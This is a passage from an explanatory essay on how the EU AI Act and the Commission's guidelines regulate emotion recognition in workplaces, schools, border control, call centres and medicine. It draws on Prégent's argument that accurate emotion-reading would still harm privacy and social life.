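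The Act separates a visible movement from its interpretation, much as FACS does. Detecting a smile is not emotion recognition, while concluding from the smile that someone is happy is. These examples from the Commission's guidelines show where it draws the lines:

| Use | Emotion recognition? | Does the workplace and education ban apply? |
|---|---|---|
| A broadcaster counts how often its newsreaders smile | No | No |
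| Software infers from a missing smile that an employee is angry with customers | Yes | Yes |
| A call centre tracks its customers' anger from their voices | Yes | No |
| A university tracks students' anxiety during an online exam | Yes | Yes |
| A bank's cameras lead it to conclude that a customer is about to commit a robbery | Yes | No, if there are safeguards and the bank does not track staff |
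| A system warns a professional driver who is getting tired | No | No |

Recital 44, one of the numbered explanations that precede the Act's articles, explains the ban by referring to "serious concerns about the scientific basis" of these systems. The shortcomings it lists include "limited reliability, the lack of specificity and the limited generalisability", three of the four criteria in the 2019 review, which the European Commission cites in a footnote. The fourth criterion, validity, is not on the list, so a supplier could show that its software agreed with observers in thirty countries and claim to have addressed the recital's concerns without testing the software against what anyone actually felt.

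### A ban that depends on the place

Article 5 of the Act prohibits companies from selling or using AI systems to infer emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. The Commission interprets both terms broadly. A workplace can be a shop floor, a car or a video call, and the ban protects job applicants as well as employees. The ban would stop an employer from using software to judge the emotional tone of a team's video meetings, a use that sellers of mood-monitoring products advertise.

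The scientific critique doesn't explain why the ban covers only workplaces and schools. A scowl is no better a sign of anger in a cashier than in a customer, yet a shop may use the technology to look for angry customers but not angry cashiers. Recital 44 justifies the ban by the imbalance of power between employers and workers, or between schools and students. An employee who objects to the camera may lose her job, whereas a customer can usually shop somewhere else.

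The exceptions are narrow. According to the European Commission, "safety" means protecting life and health, so an employer can't invoke it to prevent theft or to monitor stress generally. An employer may watch for high stress or poor concentration in someone who handles dangerous machines or chemicals, if it doesn't use the data to assess the person's work. "Medical" covers therapy with approved medical devices, tools that help autistic employees or students, and tools that improve access for blind or deaf people. Employers may also use emotion recognition in staff training if the results never reach the personnel department and can't affect a promotion.

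The guidelines are the Commission's opinion. Its announcement, *Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices* (2025), describes them as non-binding and states that the EU's Court of Justice has the final say on interpretation.

Outside work and education, the Act classes emotion recognition as "high-risk", so companies may use it but will have to meet further requirements. One is oversight by people who understand the system's limits and the danger of trusting it too readily. The ban on emotion recognition at work and in education took effect on 2 February 2025, and the high-risk rules were due on 2 August 2026. In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act. It kept the ban but postponed the high-risk rules, because the technical standards and the national bodies that would check compliance were late. *Digital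 Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, gives the new date for biometric systems as 2 December 2027.

European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), in a version updated in October 2026, reports that only one of the standards, on quality management, has been published so far. A company that follows the published standards will be presumed to comply with the law. If agreement with annotators counts as proof of accuracy under later standards, a system could meet them without any evidence about what people feel.

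### A camera at a border

A border agency might install a camera that measures travellers' facial landmarks and flags those who seem to be hiding something, as iBorderCtrl tried to do. The system would meet the Act's definition of emotion recognition because it infers an intention from biometric data, but the ban on its use in workplaces and education would not apply, because the traveller is neither an employee nor a student. The camera would also capture officers, but the Commission tolerates incidental screening of staff if they are not the target and are not harmed by it.

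A different part of Article 5 might apply. It prohibits predicting that a person will commit a crime solely on the basis of profiling or an assessment of their personality. An agency that searched people solely because of a facial score could breach it. However, the European Commission does not apply this ban to software that supports a human assessment based on objective, verifiable facts linked to a crime. One of its examples is a system that classifies suspicious behaviour in a crowd, with a person reviewing the result. That review is a safeguard only if the officer has evidence besides the software's rating of the traveller as tense, such as a knife or a forged passport.

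The high-risk rules would require more of the agency, but COBALT's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, another law firm's summary, gives December 2027 as their starting date for border control as well. Until then, border control, the use with the least scientific support, faces fewer restrictions than an employer's mood tracker. The imbalance of power doesn't justify the difference, because a traveller at passport control can't walk away any more easily than an employee can.

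### A model in a call centre

Suppose a call centre buys a multimodal model that analyses the voices and words on each call. It is allowed to use the model to alert an agent that a customer is getting angry, but not to inform a manager that the agent is getting angry, even if both are on the same recording.

The model is probably about as accurate for one speaker as for the other, but its mistakes have different consequences. If it wrongly reports that a customer is angry, the agent spends a minute soothing them unnecessarily, but if it wrongly reports that the agent is angry, she may lose a bonus. The distinction makes sense given these consequences, but it is awkward to apply because the agent speaks on every call, and the company would have to make sure that the software draws no conclusions about her. The Act also gives customers some protection. Since 2 August 2026, as COBALT notes,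 its transparency duties have required companies to tell people when an emotion recognition system is in use.

The definition leaves out written text, which is not biometric data, and this gap matters more here than at the border. A company could transcribe its calls, delete the sound, analyse only the words, and then argue that it was not using an emotion recognition system for customers or staff. Yet in El-Tawil and colleagues' experiments, words were a better guide than sound to how positive or negative people said they felt. People who worry mainly about false readings might accept lighter rules for the more accurate method, but those who worry about privacy should want stricter ones, because an employer learns more about its staff from accurate readings.

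### If the software were right

The philosopher Alexandra Prégent, who defended her dissertation at Leiden University in September 2026, starts from this second worry. In Leiden University's *What would happen to human interaction if AI could read our emotions?* (2026), she asks what would follow if these systems worked. The case against emotion recognition has so far rested largely on its errors, and that case weakens as accuracy improves.

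One of her scenarios, according to a Ukrainian news article about the dissertation, *Искусственный интеллект и распознавание эмоций* (2026), concerns a surgeon preparing for a difficult operation. He is distressed by a painful divorce and worry about his child. The hospital's system detects his distress and treats it as a risk. The hospital takes him off the operation, and he has to tell his employer about his private life to defend himself.

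Part of the problem here is still validity. If ten of a hospital's 200 surgeons are distressed one morning, a perfect detector of distress flags all ten. If only one of them would operate badly, a hospital that acts on the detector keeps nine capable surgeons out of the operating theatre. The detector has identified the emotion correctly, but the hospital has also inferred that a distressed surgeon will operate badly, and that inference needs separate evidence.

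The privacy argument would hold even if the system could also tell which surgeons would operate well. The nine would keep their places on the list, but their employer would still know that each of them was in distress, and they would have had no say in whether to reveal it. Better software can't remove this harm, because the harm is that the employer knows something true about them.

Prégent (2026), in *Technosocial risks of 'ideal' emotion recognition technologies*, argues that people need some control over what they express, and that certain social goods depend on it. A nurse can stay calm at a bedside without deceiving the patient, and a guest can look delighted with a dull present out of kindness. If a device revealed what they really felt, the calm and the delight would lose much of their use. She fears a drift towards constant "affective auditing", in which people trust a machine's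 reading over what someone says and does. She concludes that accuracy does not straightforwardly justify using such systems and may sometimes be a reason to restrict them. She wants regulators to start by identifying what emotional expression does in a particular setting, and to protect that.

A supporter of the technology could answer that people already judge one another's feelings, often badly. The anxious traveller whom officers search because of his name would be better off with a machine that could tell fear of flying from fear of arrest. That may be right for him, but the argument compares an accurate machine with a prejudiced officer, and an agency could also deal with the prejudice by searching people at random, without revealing anyone's feelings. The argument is stronger when people ask to have their emotions read. According to the news article, Prégent herself accepts that the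 technology could help to diagnose neurological disorders early or assist people who struggle to recognize emotions.

The AI Act's limits rest only partly on low accuracy, which the same article describes as their main basis. Recital 44 also states that emotion recognition can be intrusive and lead to discrimination, and the exceptions to the ban depend on a system's purpose, not its accuracy. A company that proved it could read employees' moods perfectly would still not be allowed to sell the product to their employers. But that proof would remove the recital's scientific argument, and lawmakers who wanted to keep the ban would need to defend it on grounds like Prégent's.

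### Tired drivers and patients

Some permitted uses are well justified, and driver safety is the clearest example. The Act treats fatigue as a physical state, so a system that warns a tired driver falls outside the definition of emotion recognition. Treating fatigue differently also makes scientific sense, because researchers can check a drowsiness detector against how far drivers drift from their lane or how late they brake, without relying on anyone's judgment of a face.

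Errors also do less harm. Suppose that drivers are drowsy on 50 of 1,000 night journeys, and that a detector catches 40 of these but also sounds on 95 of the other 950. Only about 30% of its warnings are right. That may be acceptable for a chime that suggests a coffee break, as long as it doesn't annoy drivers into switching it off, but it is far too low to justify dismissing a lorry driver. The exclusion for fatigue doesn't cover using a camera to judge whether passengers feel unsafe, because that would be inferring an emotion.

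Medical uses have other advantages. A patient can provide the recordings and self-ratings that a personal model needs, and if the software reports that she is getting worse, her doctor can ask her whether she is. These advantages don't make the software accurate, and the phone studies of depression give little reason to assume it is. An exception for medical purposes allows a device in a workplace or school, but its makers still have to show that it works. The same goes for tools that help autistic people. Like Seeing AI, they would do better to describe how someone looks than how she feels.

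Pain is a harder case. A wince may be some of the best evidence a nurse has about a patient who can't speak, and researchers could test a pain detector during procedures known to hurt. But people also wince at bad news or a bright light, so inferring pain from a face is still a reverse inference. The Act classes pain, like fatigue, as a physical state, which puts it outside the definition of emotion recognition. An employer who filmed warehouse workers to see which of them were in pain would therefore not be breaking the ban on emotion recognition, though data protection law would still apply.
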